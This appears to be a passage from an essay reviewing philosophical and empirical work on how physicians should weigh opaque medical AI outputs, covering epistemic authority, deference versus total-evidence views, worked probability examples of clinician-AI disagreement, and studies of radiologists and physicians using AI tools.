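Funer also replies to London's comparison between a physician's judgement and an opaque system. He points out that a patient can question a physician but not the system, and argues that questioning is how the patient finds out whether the physician deserves trust.

London's best answer is that people often rationalise. A physician can give a sensible reason for a decision she made out of habit, and several reasons might fit the same decision. Durán and Jongsma cite a related argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that people can effectively inspect human decisions and object to holding AI to a higher standard. If a physician's explanation does not show how she reached her judgement, it is hard to see why a system that gives no explanation is so much worse.

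A physician's explanation can be useful even if it is a rationalisation. Suppose an oncologist says she favours chemotherapy because cancer has spread to two lymph nodes. Her patient can ask another specialist whether affected nodes raise the risk of relapse, and the answer does not depend on what the oncologist was thinking. London's comparison shows that humans and neural networks can both be opaque about how they reached a conclusion, but a physician can still offer reasons that other people can test.

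A physician can sometimes confirm an opaque output herself. Berman Chan, in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls this using AI as a "co-pilot" and compares it to a spelling checker. A writer can see that an underlined word is misspelt without knowing how the program found it, and a physician may likewise recognise a suggested diagnosis as correct once she has considered it. Funer's objection has little force in such cases, because she can defend the diagnosis with her own reasons. The objection matters when she cannot confirm the output independently, which is also where a system more accurate than physicians could help patients most.

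### Authority that comes from a method

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) raise a different objection in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. They ask what kind of knowledge an AI system offers, drawing on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's account of authority.

In *Doctor Knows Best*, Popowicz (2021) tries to explain how physicians can be authorities even though good medical decisions also depend on patients' preferences and values. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou present his view, an authority can tell others what counts as a good reason for a belief, what the state of the evidence is, and how to go about answering a question. Her opinion carries weight because it results from a practice that tends to reach the truth and that she knows how to take part in. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, he describes an authority as someone whose expertise gives others access to a practice they could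 not otherwise use.

On this account, a physician can be an authority on a tumour without having the most true beliefs about it. She could predict relapse less accurately than a program and still be the person who knows how to test such predictions.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine and machine learning use different methods. Medical researchers form and test hypotheses to find causes that hold generally. Machine learning finds correlations in large datasets, and these may not hold outside the setting that produced them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that AI cannot be an epistemic authority in medicine as long as the aim of medicine is to know why something happens as well as that it happens, and that AI should be one of the tools physicians use.

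They also reply to London that although medicine has gaps in its causal knowledge, it has institutions that try to close them, including medical training and randomised trials. Following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, they say that the fact that something works is a practical reason to use it but no reason to think it true.

This answer has two weaknesses. First, a randomised trial can show that a treatment causes an improvement without showing how. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves note that evidence-based medicine ranks such trials as the strongest evidence and reasoning about mechanisms as the weakest. If evidence-based medicine can justify using lithium without a known mechanism, it could also justify using an opaque system that improved patients' health in a trial. Second, the sharp line between practical reasons and reasons for belief is open to dispute. If dose-AI usually gives the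 right dose, Durán and Jongsma would say that its reliability is a reason to believe that the next dose is right.

A stricter view of causal evidence would avoid the first weakness. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim needs evidence of a mechanism as well as statistical evidence. But applied strictly, this standard would also cast doubt on the claim that lithium stabilises mood, and few physicians would stop prescribing lithium for that reason.

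Popowicz's account still supports the more modest conclusion that a physician can learn to judge whether a system's validation study was sound and explain that judgement to a patient. A system can predict a relapse without being able to make that judgement. The physician therefore keeps some authority even when she cannot explain an individual output, which also qualifies Funer's conclusion.

### Is a model like lithium?

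The lithium analogy is limited because a drug is the same substance in every patient. Researchers can give it to a group of people, measure what happens and attribute the result to that substance. A model, however, produces a new recommendation for each patient. A psychiatrist can therefore learn about the treatment she is about to prescribe from a trial of lithium, but she learns little about a particular recommendation from a model's average accuracy.

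Chan thinks the analogy fails for a related reason. A physician who prescribes lithium knows which facts about her patient and the drug led her to choose it, but she cannot tell which facts led an opaque system to its recommendation. A defender of opaque systems could reply that she can look up trials of whatever treatment the system recommends. Chan answers that if those trials cover her patient's illness, the physician can confirm the recommendation herself and is using the system as a co-pilot. The difficulty arises when the system recommends a drug that researchers have tested only for other illnesses. The physician then has no relevant trial to consult, but these are also the cases in which a system that combines vast amounts of data might find something new.

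The analogy works better if lithium is compared with the use of the system as a whole. Researchers could randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, as a Swedish team did for AI-supported mammography screening. The trial would test a policy, such as showing physicians the system's estimate before they decide on chemotherapy. An average benefit could still hide harm to some patients, as it can with drugs.

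Véliz and colleagues also point out that the way aspirin works does not change, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even a model that stays the same can become wrong because the world has changed. In their example, people in one postal district have a high risk of severe cancer because of a toxic factory. When a scan is unclear, a system correctly favours a serious diagnosis for patients from that district. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may still favour that diagnosis, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm.

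If an AI system recommended unnecessary operations, people would not easily notice, because the patients would recover and each recovery would look like a success for the system. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, can reveal such overtreatment. That may be too strong, because physicians could also learn something from patients who declined surgery, although those patients might differ from the rest in other ways. But the example shows that a long record of apparent success can mislead people.

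A retrained system may no longer be the one that researchers tested. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, users cannot in practice predict a model's final state from its training data. A manufacturer that changed a drug's active ingredient could not rely on the old trials alone. Similarly, a trial of last year's model supports this year's version only if someone has shown that the two behave alike in the ways that matter.

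### What evidence would make the analogy hold?

Developers usually test a model on cases kept out of its training data. Suppose a new system finds 90 of 100 cancers in stored scans, where radiologists found 80. This does not mean that patients will live longer. Radiologists might ignore the system when it is right, or follow it when it is wrong. The ten additional cancers might grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms, in which case treating them would only do harm. A trial that follows patients can detect these effects because it includes how physicians use the output and what happens afterwards.

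| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | The system is often right about similar records | Whether it works elsewhere and whether patients benefit |
| Accuracy at other hospitals | The system also works on those hospitals' patients | Whether physicians use it well and whether patients benefit |
| A randomised trial of care with and without the system | Using the system changed the outcomes that researchers measured | Whether a later version, or another hospital, would have the same results |
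| Regular checks after adoption | The current version is still accurate | Overtreatment, if no comparison group remains |

For the analogy with drugs to hold, a hospital would need a trial of the AI version it uses, or good evidence that changes since the trial had not altered the system's behaviour in important ways. The trial would need to cover similar patients and the same task, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Test-set accuracy is closer to a promising laboratory result for a new drug, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval.

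Suppose the watchmaker's oncologist had such a trial, in which patients whose oncologists used the system lived as long as the others, and fewer had permanently numb fingers because fewer received chemotherapy. She could then tell him that using the system had helped people like him, although nobody knows how it reaches its estimates. A psychiatrist can say roughly the same about lithium. Unlike the psychiatrist, she could not say which facts about her patient had led to the recommendation.

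## What should a physician do when she and the system disagree?

A trial can show that patients do better on average when physicians use a system, but a physician still has to decide what to do when the system contradicts her about one patient. Suppose a chest physician concludes from a scan that a small spot in a patient's lung is a harmless scar, but an opaque system classifies it as cancer. Funer described such cases as a stalemate because the physician cannot ask the system for reasons. She may still know how often she and the system are each right, and philosophers disagree about how much that should count against her own reading of the scan.

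### Replacing her reasons with the system's verdict

Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, which she modelled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In Raz's theory, a legitimate directive replaces a citizen's own reasons for acting. Zagzebski thinks an authority can replace a person's own reasons for believing in the same way, and she allows that an object can be an authority as well as a person. On her view, if the system is an authority on lung scans, the physician should set aside what she noticed and believe that the teacher has cancer because the system classified the spot as cancerous.

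The main argument for preemption, found in both Raz and Zagzebski, is based on track records. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies it to software. If an authority is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its verdict every time. If you mix in your own reasons, you will sometimes overrule it and risk being wrong more often. The argument is especially attractive for someone who has no view of her own or whose reasons conflict. Lange adds that some systems with narrow tasks don't get tired and lack certain human biases.

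In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright objects that political and epistemic authority are too different for Raz's arguments to carry over. One difference is that a government can make it right to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, but no authority can give the teacher cancer by believing that he has it. The track-record argument can still hold despite this objection, because it is a claim about how often people end up with true beliefs, which simple arithmetic can test.

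### What two accuracy figures imply

Suppose that the system is right about 90% of such scans and the physician about 80%. Half of the patients have cancer, and each party is equally accurate for patients with and without it. Their errors are independent, so a scan that misleads the physician is no more likely than any other to mislead the system. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
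|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The question has only two answers, so when the physician and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right about 180 of these. The chance that it is right about the teacher is therefore 180/260, or 69%.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the physician's, and *b* the share of cases that both get right. The system alone is right in *a* − *b* of all cases and the physician alone in *d* − *b*, so when they disagree, the system is right in this share of cases:

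(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *d* − 2*b*)

With independent errors, *b* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the two tend to get the same scans right, *b* might be 0.75, and the answer rises to 0.15/0.20, or 75%. The answer is 100% at the upper limit of 0.80, where the physician is never right when the system is wrong, and 67% at the lower limit of 0.70, where they are never both wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how the physician and the system did on the same patients, because it cannot work out the figure from two separate accuracy studies.

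If the system is more accurate than the physician overall, it is right more often than she is in the cases where they disagree, however often both are right. So if she knows nothing else that bears on the case, she should accept the system's answer, as the track-record argument recommends.

But preemption gives her the wrong degree of confidence. If she replaced her reasons with the system's verdict, she could base her confidence only on its 90% record. To reach 69%, she would have to count her own reading as evidence, which preemption rules out. The difference could matter to the teacher, because a physician who is 69% sure has more reason to order another test before anyone operates.

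Preemption also fails to account for how common cancer is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had it, and the physician and the system were as accurate as before, the system would report cancer against her judgement in 85 cases and be right in nine of them, or 11%. It would still be right in 69% of all disagreements, but that figure would badly mislead her about this one.

### Weighing the verdict with her reasons

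On the total evidence view, the physician adds the system's verdict to her other reasons and weighs it by its record. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption has especially bad results when a person and an authority already agree. In the example, the physician and the system agree about 740 patients and are right about 720 (97%) of them. A physician who discarded her own reading would be only 90% confident about those patients, although her evidence justified more confidence.

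Always adding the system's reasons to her own can also lead the physician astray. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. If developers had trained the system to imitate this physician's readings, for instance, she would learn little from its agreement.

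Lange thinks opacity worsens three familiar objections to preemption. One is that an authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows. When a system has an excellent record, its users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Another is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad authority. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which can alert others that something is wrong, but Lange says that AI systems give no such signs. That claim best fits systems that return only a verdict, since others display how uncertain they are.

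The third objection is that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their beliefs. A physician who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct at least part of the colleague's reasoning. If she defers to a black box in the same way, she gives up her own grounds without gaining new ones.

Defenders of preemption can reply that these objections are reasons to limit the view. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version that allows people to rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. Applying this version to physicians requires deciding how wide that range should be for them.

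Lange names Wolkenstein and Hauswald among the few philosophers who have applied this debate to AI. Wolkenstein (2024) suggests that people distrust black boxes partly because they fear having to replace their own beliefs with the output, as preemption requires. If preemption is false, nobody has to do that, so the fear does not justify rejecting the systems. But the arguments against preemption also imply that people should keep some safeguards, so he recommends a limited mistrust that increases with the stakes for the patient. He admits that he has no data showing that this fear drives distrust, and he does not say how high the stakes must be before a safeguard is necessary.

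Wolkenstein's advice depends on what the physician already believes. If she has no opinion, she can accept a proven system's recommendation much as she would accept a specialist's. If she agrees with the system, she can count the agreement as further support. If they disagree, she should compare their credentials. For this comparison, Wolkenstein borrows five kinds of evidence that Alvin Goldman proposed for laypeople choosing between two experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people qualified to assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The physician cannot examine an opaque system's argument directly, but she can look at independent audits, the training data, and results from other hospitals. Wolkenstein adds that a second algorithm could also serve as a safeguard by checking the first.

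### Adding a finding that neither record reflects

Comparing credentials still leaves out what the physician knows about this patient. Suppose that after her diagnosis, another hospital sends a scan of the teacher from four years ago, and the spot looks the same. Cancers usually grow, so this supports her diagnosis of a scar. Suppose also that in cases where she and the system disagree in this way, a scar is five times as likely as a cancer to look unchanged after four years.

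Before the old scan arrived, the odds that the system was right were 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. An unchanged old scan is five times as likely if the physician is right as if the system is right, so she divides 2.25 by 5 and gets odds of 0.45 to 1. The chance that the system is right falls from 69% to 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. Counting patients gives the same result: if an unchanged old scan were found for 10% of the 180 patients about whom the system was right and 50% of the 80 about whom the physician was right, the system would be right about 18 of those 58 patients, or about 31%.

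She should now prefer her own diagnosis, even though the system is more accurate overall. Any finding that favours her diagnosis by more than 2.25 to 1 would justify the same choice. With a weaker finding, the system's diagnosis would still be more likely to be correct.

The calculation works only if neither accuracy figure already reflects the finding. If the physician normally looks up old scans before making a diagnosis, her 80% already includes their benefit, and she would be counting it twice. She can avoid this mistake with her own figure because she knows how she works, but she may not know enough about how the system works to avoid it with the system's figure.

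The system may have had access to the report on the earlier scan, or it may have responded to the smooth edge of the spot in the new image, which could be a sign of slow growth. If it had fully used the evidence that the spot was stable and still classified it as cancer, the old scan would add nothing, and the chance that the system was right would remain 69%. If it had used only part of that evidence, the old scan might favour her answer by two to one instead of five to one, and the chance would be about 53%. She cannot tell which figure applies, and therefore which diagnosis is better supported.

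If she disagreed with a colleague, she would ask whether he had seen the old scan. With an interpretable model, she could check whether growth was one of its inputs and how much weight it had. If the system were opaque, a list of its inputs would help her a little, because it could rule out direct use of the old scan, though the system might still have picked up the same information from something else.

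If the system lets her enter the finding, she can run it again. A change in its answer to "scar" would suggest that it had not fully used the information before. If the answer stays the same, she still cannot tell whether the system had already taken the finding into account or gives it no weight. A hospital could learn more by collecting past disagreements in which an old scan supported the physician and counting who was right. This would show how much the finding adds without anyone having to explain the system, although collecting enough cases might take years.

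In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point out that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for a physician to see which factors shaped its recommendation. A system that reads only today's scan may be less accurate than one that also reads the patient's whole record, but the physician can correct it more easily because she has a better idea of what it missed.

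### Lange's four conditions

Lange offers a rule that does not require odds. By default, a person should defer to a system that has proved itself a reliable authority. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. Undermined reliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
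3. Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. Novel evidence: she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to apply. The chest physician should not defer if developers tested the system only on smokers and the teacher has never smoked, or if it repeatedly mistakes old tuberculosis scars for tumours. The third could apply if an equally reliable specialist read the scan as she did.

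The fourth condition could be so easy to meet that the default almost never applies. A physician who has talked to her patient and examined him nearly always knows something that the system may have missed. Opacity makes the condition even easier to meet, because she can seldom rule out that the system overlooked her reason for disagreeing. Taken literally, the rule would let her decline to defer because the teacher looked well or mentioned that his cough had gone, even if neither fact was much evidence about the spot.

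Deference would still be reasonable in some cases, such as when a physician sees only an image and has no opinion about it, and so has no independent reasons to offer. Pozzi and colleagues mention software that detects diabetic eye disease in images as one of the few cases in which an output can stand on its own. But such cases involve little disagreement, and a rule for disagreements should cover other cases too.

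The condition would work better if it took account of how strong the new evidence is. In the lung example, the physician should overrule the system if her new evidence favours her answer by more than 2.25 to 1. If the system were right 99% of the time, with errors still independent of hers, it would be right in 198 disagreements for every 8 in which she was right, or about 25 to 1. A finding that favoured her answer by 5 to 1 would reduce those odds to about 5 to 1, and she should still accept the system's answer. She should therefore defer when the system is much more accurate than she is and her additional evidence is weak.

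Lange's rule allows this amendment, because a person who reconsiders her deference may still decide to defer. The amendment also fits his definition of the total evidence view better than a choice between deferring and withholding does, since on that definition an output contributes to a person's reasons. Without it, his rule resembles preemption with a list of exceptions, so he and a moderate preemptionist such as Hexsel may be closer than their labels suggest. But the amendment makes the rule harder to follow, because few physicians know by what factor a given finding should change their confidence.

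Lange adds, in support of his view, that physicians who have to look for overlooked evidence will keep practising their skills, and that their search gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. He gives no data on whether skills last longer under such a rule. He also thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority, though he thinks rigorously tested imaging software comes close.

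### Does it matter whether the system is an authority?

Both preemption and Lange's default assume that software can be an epistemic authority. Lange follows Hauswald (2025), who introduced the idea of artificial epistemic authorities, systems that play a role similar to that of human authorities. The idea is easiest to accept if authority requires a superior position and reliability, but not beliefs or an intention to communicate. Lange thinks AI systems so plausibly serve as authorities already that people should reject definitions that exclude them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI as a source of testimony, counts Hauswald among philosophers who revise human-centred concepts to suit AI.

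Ferrario, Facchini and Termine take the opposite approach in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, so high accuracy alone does not oblige people to rely on the systems' predictions. But if a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. On this account, the teacher should look for authority in the physician working with the system.

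The hybrid account describes agreement better than disagreement. If the physician and the system give opposite answers about the spot, she still needs a way to decide what the pair should conclude.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and human experts against a similar attack by Boisseau. They say the analogy was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

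The dispute has limited effect on the lung example, because the physician can reason from a 90% success rate in the same way whether it belongs to a specialist or to a laboratory test. Treating the source as an authority would add a duty to defer to it. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that Arnon Keren's preemptive account of authority suits neither physicians nor systems. They would rather drop the question of who has authority and ask what each party contributes. That fits the total evidence view, under which the physician can learn from a system without settling what kind of thing it is.

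### Asking another physician

If the physician cannot tell what the system has taken into account, she could ask someone who can explain their reasoning. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose that a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if a diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. Under their rule, she doesn't need to do anything further if the system agrees with her.

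Kempt and Nagel, like Funer, stress that a physician can exchange reasons with a colleague but not with a system. If she followed whichever of the two was more accurate, she would have a decision, but the disagreement would remain unresolved. If she adjusted the system's settings until it gave an answer that looked sensible, it would no longer be a check on her. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the whole burden of justification falls on her, so she cannot dismiss the output without saying why.

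They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with the physician's diagnosis and dies before he can explain why. In their view, she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. The example is less decisive than they suggest. She could still take responsibility for giving his opinion some weight, and it would be odd to ignore it completely.

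It also matters whether the physician or the system makes a diagnosis first. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) acknowledges that a physician might wait for the system's output and then construct a diagnosis to match. It suggests designing systems that respond only to a diagnosis she has already made, and appealing to professional ethics.

Kempt and Nagel care mainly about responsibility, but their rule also affects accuracy. In the lung example, it would send 260 of the 1,000 patients to a second physician. Suppose she is also right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of the first physician's and the system's, and her answer is final. She would diagnose 208 of the 260 correctly, compared with 180 for the system. Adding the 720 patients whom the first physician and the system both diagnosed correctly gives 928 correct diagnoses, rather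 than the 900 there would be if the first physician always followed the system.

But physicians have similar training and may find the same scans misleading. Suppose the second physician is right half the time when the first is wrong and 87.5% of the time when the first is right, which keeps her overall accuracy at 80%. She would then be right about 90 of the 180 patients whom the first physician misdiagnosed and 70 of the other 80. The total would fall to 880 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 if everyone had followed the system. In practice, a second physician could also discuss the case and spot an error that a simple vote would miss. Even so, a hospital should find out whether its second opinions are independent enough to help.

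Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, criticise the other half of the rule, which treats agreement as unproblematic. They argue that the burden of justification is the same whether the physician and the system agree or disagree, because they can agree and both be wrong. With independent errors, both are wrong about 20 of the 1,000 patients. If both are right about the same 75% of patients, as in the earlier variation, both are wrong about 50. Disagreements also fall from 260 to 200, so Kempt and Nagel's rule would trigger fewer checks while more errors went unnoticed.

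Kempt and Nagel limit their rule to places with enough physicians. They think the need for care outweighs concerns about responsibility where patients would otherwise get no diagnosis. There may also be no time for a second opinion, as in Pozzi and colleagues' case of a patient who needs an urgent decision about treatment.

### When there are more than two answers

The patient is a 75-year-old man with a small blood clot in his lung. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but he has a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease, and physicians disagree about whether such small clots always need treatment. An imaginary system recommends a full dose. His physician prefers to monitor him without drugs, partly because he seems stable and partly because a previous experience has made him afraid of bleeding.

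Waiting for a colleague's opinion could be dangerous if the patient does need treatment, and the colleague might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any general policy of deferring to the system or overruling it. They favour treating the disagreement as a sign that the case is uncertain, which may lead the physician to reconsider something she had taken for granted. She could repeat a test, look for more evidence, or choose a shorter course of blood thinners.

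This advice to compromise is sensible for treatments, where the options often lie on a scale, but it doesn't settle yes-or-no questions such as whether the teacher has cancer. A compromise can also be worse than either proposal. A short course of blood thinners might cause bleeding without giving enough protection, so the physician needs evidence for that treatment itself.

The formula for the lung scan does not apply here, because it assumes that exactly one of two answers is right. The physician and the system might agree about the clot and even about the chances of each outcome, yet recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. If that is why they disagree, the physician can explain both dangers to the patient and ask which he would rather risk.

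## How do physicians use unexplained recommendations in practice?

The calculations for the lung scan assume that the physician thinks about how much weight to give the system's answer. In practice she may not. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a spot is cancer, and the system puts the chance at 80%. She can ignore the output and stay at 20%, adopt it and report 80%, or average the two and report 50%. She can also look at the scan again and decide based on that second look. Or she can use the system only for confirmation, feeling more confident when it agrees with her and disregarding it when it doesn't.

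These responses are hard to tell apart in a hospital's records. A radiologist who ignores the system may file the same report as one who looks again and finds a good reason to overrule it. Researchers have to watch physicians at work, question them or run experiments to see the difference.

### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each of the three departments they studied used a neural network that gave results without explaining them. In the lung department, the tool circled suspected nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous) on CT scans. In the breast department, it marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In the children's department,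 it estimated "bone age", a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from a hand X-ray. Published studies had found that all three tools performed about as well as radiologists.

Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists who made their own judgement before they looked at the AI tool's output. In every department, the output differed from that judgement in most of the observed cases, and the radiologists became less certain when it did. But only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses in response to the tool.

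When the tool circled something unexpected, lung radiologists zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another quickly worked out that two circles marked normal parts of the ribcage. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They never learned why the tool had circled a spot, but they could often find out whether the spot was a nodule. A radiologist who confirms a nodule this way can defend her diagnosis with her own reasons, much as Chan's writer can see for himself that an underlined word is misspelt.

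The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the areas the tool marked and dismissed them as false alarms. They each assessed more than 100 patients a day, usually in under three minutes per patient. They also disregarded the tool when it did not mark an area that worried them, and one said she could not cancel a biopsy on that basis. One radiologist had called a patient back for more images of an area the tool had not marked, and the new images looked benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody knew the patient's long-term outcome.

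Bone age was the easiest of the three tasks. A radiologist compares the X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave estimates such as "11 years 8 months", and the radiologists could not see how anyone could be so precise. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was nearly ten. She rechecked the X-ray against the textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

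Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons the departments differed. The lung radiologists believed that the tool found nodules they would have missed, while the breast radiologists had seen years of false alarms. The breast radiologists were also under especially severe time pressure. Finally, a CT scan offers far more to re-examine than a single hand X-ray. The radiologists' seniority and general attitude to AI did not explain the difference.

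The study covered only three departments, so it cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. The kind of output probably mattered too, since a circle shows a radiologist where to look, unlike an age in months. But the mammogram tool also marked places to look, so a checkable output was not enough when nobody had time to check it. Lebovitz and colleagues also could not tell whether the lung radiologists' changes made their diagnoses more accurate.

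The study does count against one prediction, made by a leader of AI research at the hospital, that users need no explanations as long as the tool performs well. All three tools had good published results, yet the radiologists did not simply rely on them. This does not refute London's argument, which is about what physicians should do, but a hospital cannot assume that a good validation study will change how physicians behave.

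### How much weight do radiologists give the system?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to measure how much an AI's output shifts a radiologist's confidence, which observation cannot show. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays and estimated how likely various abnormalities were. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI prediction and whether they saw contextual information about the patient, such as the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

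The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The first result somewhat supports Funer's view that a physician's background knowledge helps her judge an individual patient, although reading an X-ray is a narrower task than advising someone about a vaccine.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the second result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

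Economists call the first mistake automation neglect. It can be expressed with a weight *w*:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the system's evidence)^*w*

A radiologist who uses the system's evidence fully has a *w* of 1, and one who ignores it has a *w* of 0. In the lung example, the physician's own reading puts the odds of cancer at 1 to 4. The system is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so its verdict should multiply those odds by nine, which gives 9 to 4, the same 69% as before. If her *w* were 0.5 (an illustrative value), she would multiply by three, the square root of nine. Her odds would be 3 to 4, or 43%, and she would still report a scar.

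*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more recent experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect, so the result does not depend on a single group of participants. DGP stands for data-generating process, the process that produces the evidence people see.

The second mistake matters because a radiologist and a system that look at the same X-ray can be misled by the same shadow. In the version of the lung example where the two tend to get the same scans right, the system is right in 75% of their disagreements, but a physician who assumed their errors were independent would estimate 69%. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time, but she would be 97% sure. She would therefore be too reassured when the system agrees with her and not worried enough when it disagrees.

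When the physician and the system disagree, automation neglect adds to the error because it also makes her discount the system. When they agree, the two mistakes have opposite effects, since she overestimates how much new information the agreement carries but gives that information less than its full weight.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, and the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly called for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

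Splitting the work between software and clinicians also has drawbacks. In the opinion piece *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that if software takes the routine cases, clinicians will be left with only the hardest ones while their skills decay from lack of practice. A system working alone would also lack the contextual information that helped the radiologists in the experiment. Rajpurkar told the trade magazine Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that the results might differ for systems that detect many conditions at once. He has a commercial interest in that possibility because he co-founded a company that makes such a system.

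### What changes with experience?

Radiologists in an experiment have little time to learn how good a system is. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their data cover more than 100,000 scans.

The radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one. They rejected 30% of its positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

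There are at least three possible explanations for this fall. The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, in which case they had been underusing it. They may have begun checking less carefully, or the software may have improved. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show who was right. The workload gives some reason for concern, since each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, and the breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had little time to question anything. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are too coarse a measure to reveal every missed clot or unnecessary course of blood thinners.

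Individual radiologists also varied widely around these averages. Some rejected half of the clots that the software reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Moderate users of the software agreed with it more than light or heavy users did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured associations here, so they cannot say whether heavy use leads radiologists to find more errors or whether sceptical radiologists open the software more often.

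### Physicians with a language model

In an early trial, access to a large language model did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though they could question the model, as a radiologist cannot do with an unexplained circle. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians and randomly allowed some of them to use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, alongside their usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

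The physicians with access would have scored much higher if they had copied good answers from the model. Some may have discounted answers that contradicted their own, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. They may also have written worse prompts than the researchers, who carefully prepared the ones used when the model worked alone. Written cases also favour a model, since somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Toma and Yusupov cite later evaluations in which language models did well on some final diagnoses but worse when they had to list possible diagnoses from incomplete information.

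The trial is now mainly of historical interest, and a second one by Goh and colleagues in 2025 had a different result. It tested 92 physicians on how to manage patients, for example which treatment to start. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent roughly two minutes longer on each case. The different result may be due to the task, because a management problem often has several defensible answers and a model's answer can include considerations the physician has overlooked. It cannot be due to a newer model, because both trials used GPT-4.

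*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in two busy hospitals in western China, where patients often see specialists without a referral. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. PreA asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. The report suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A third of the patients used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

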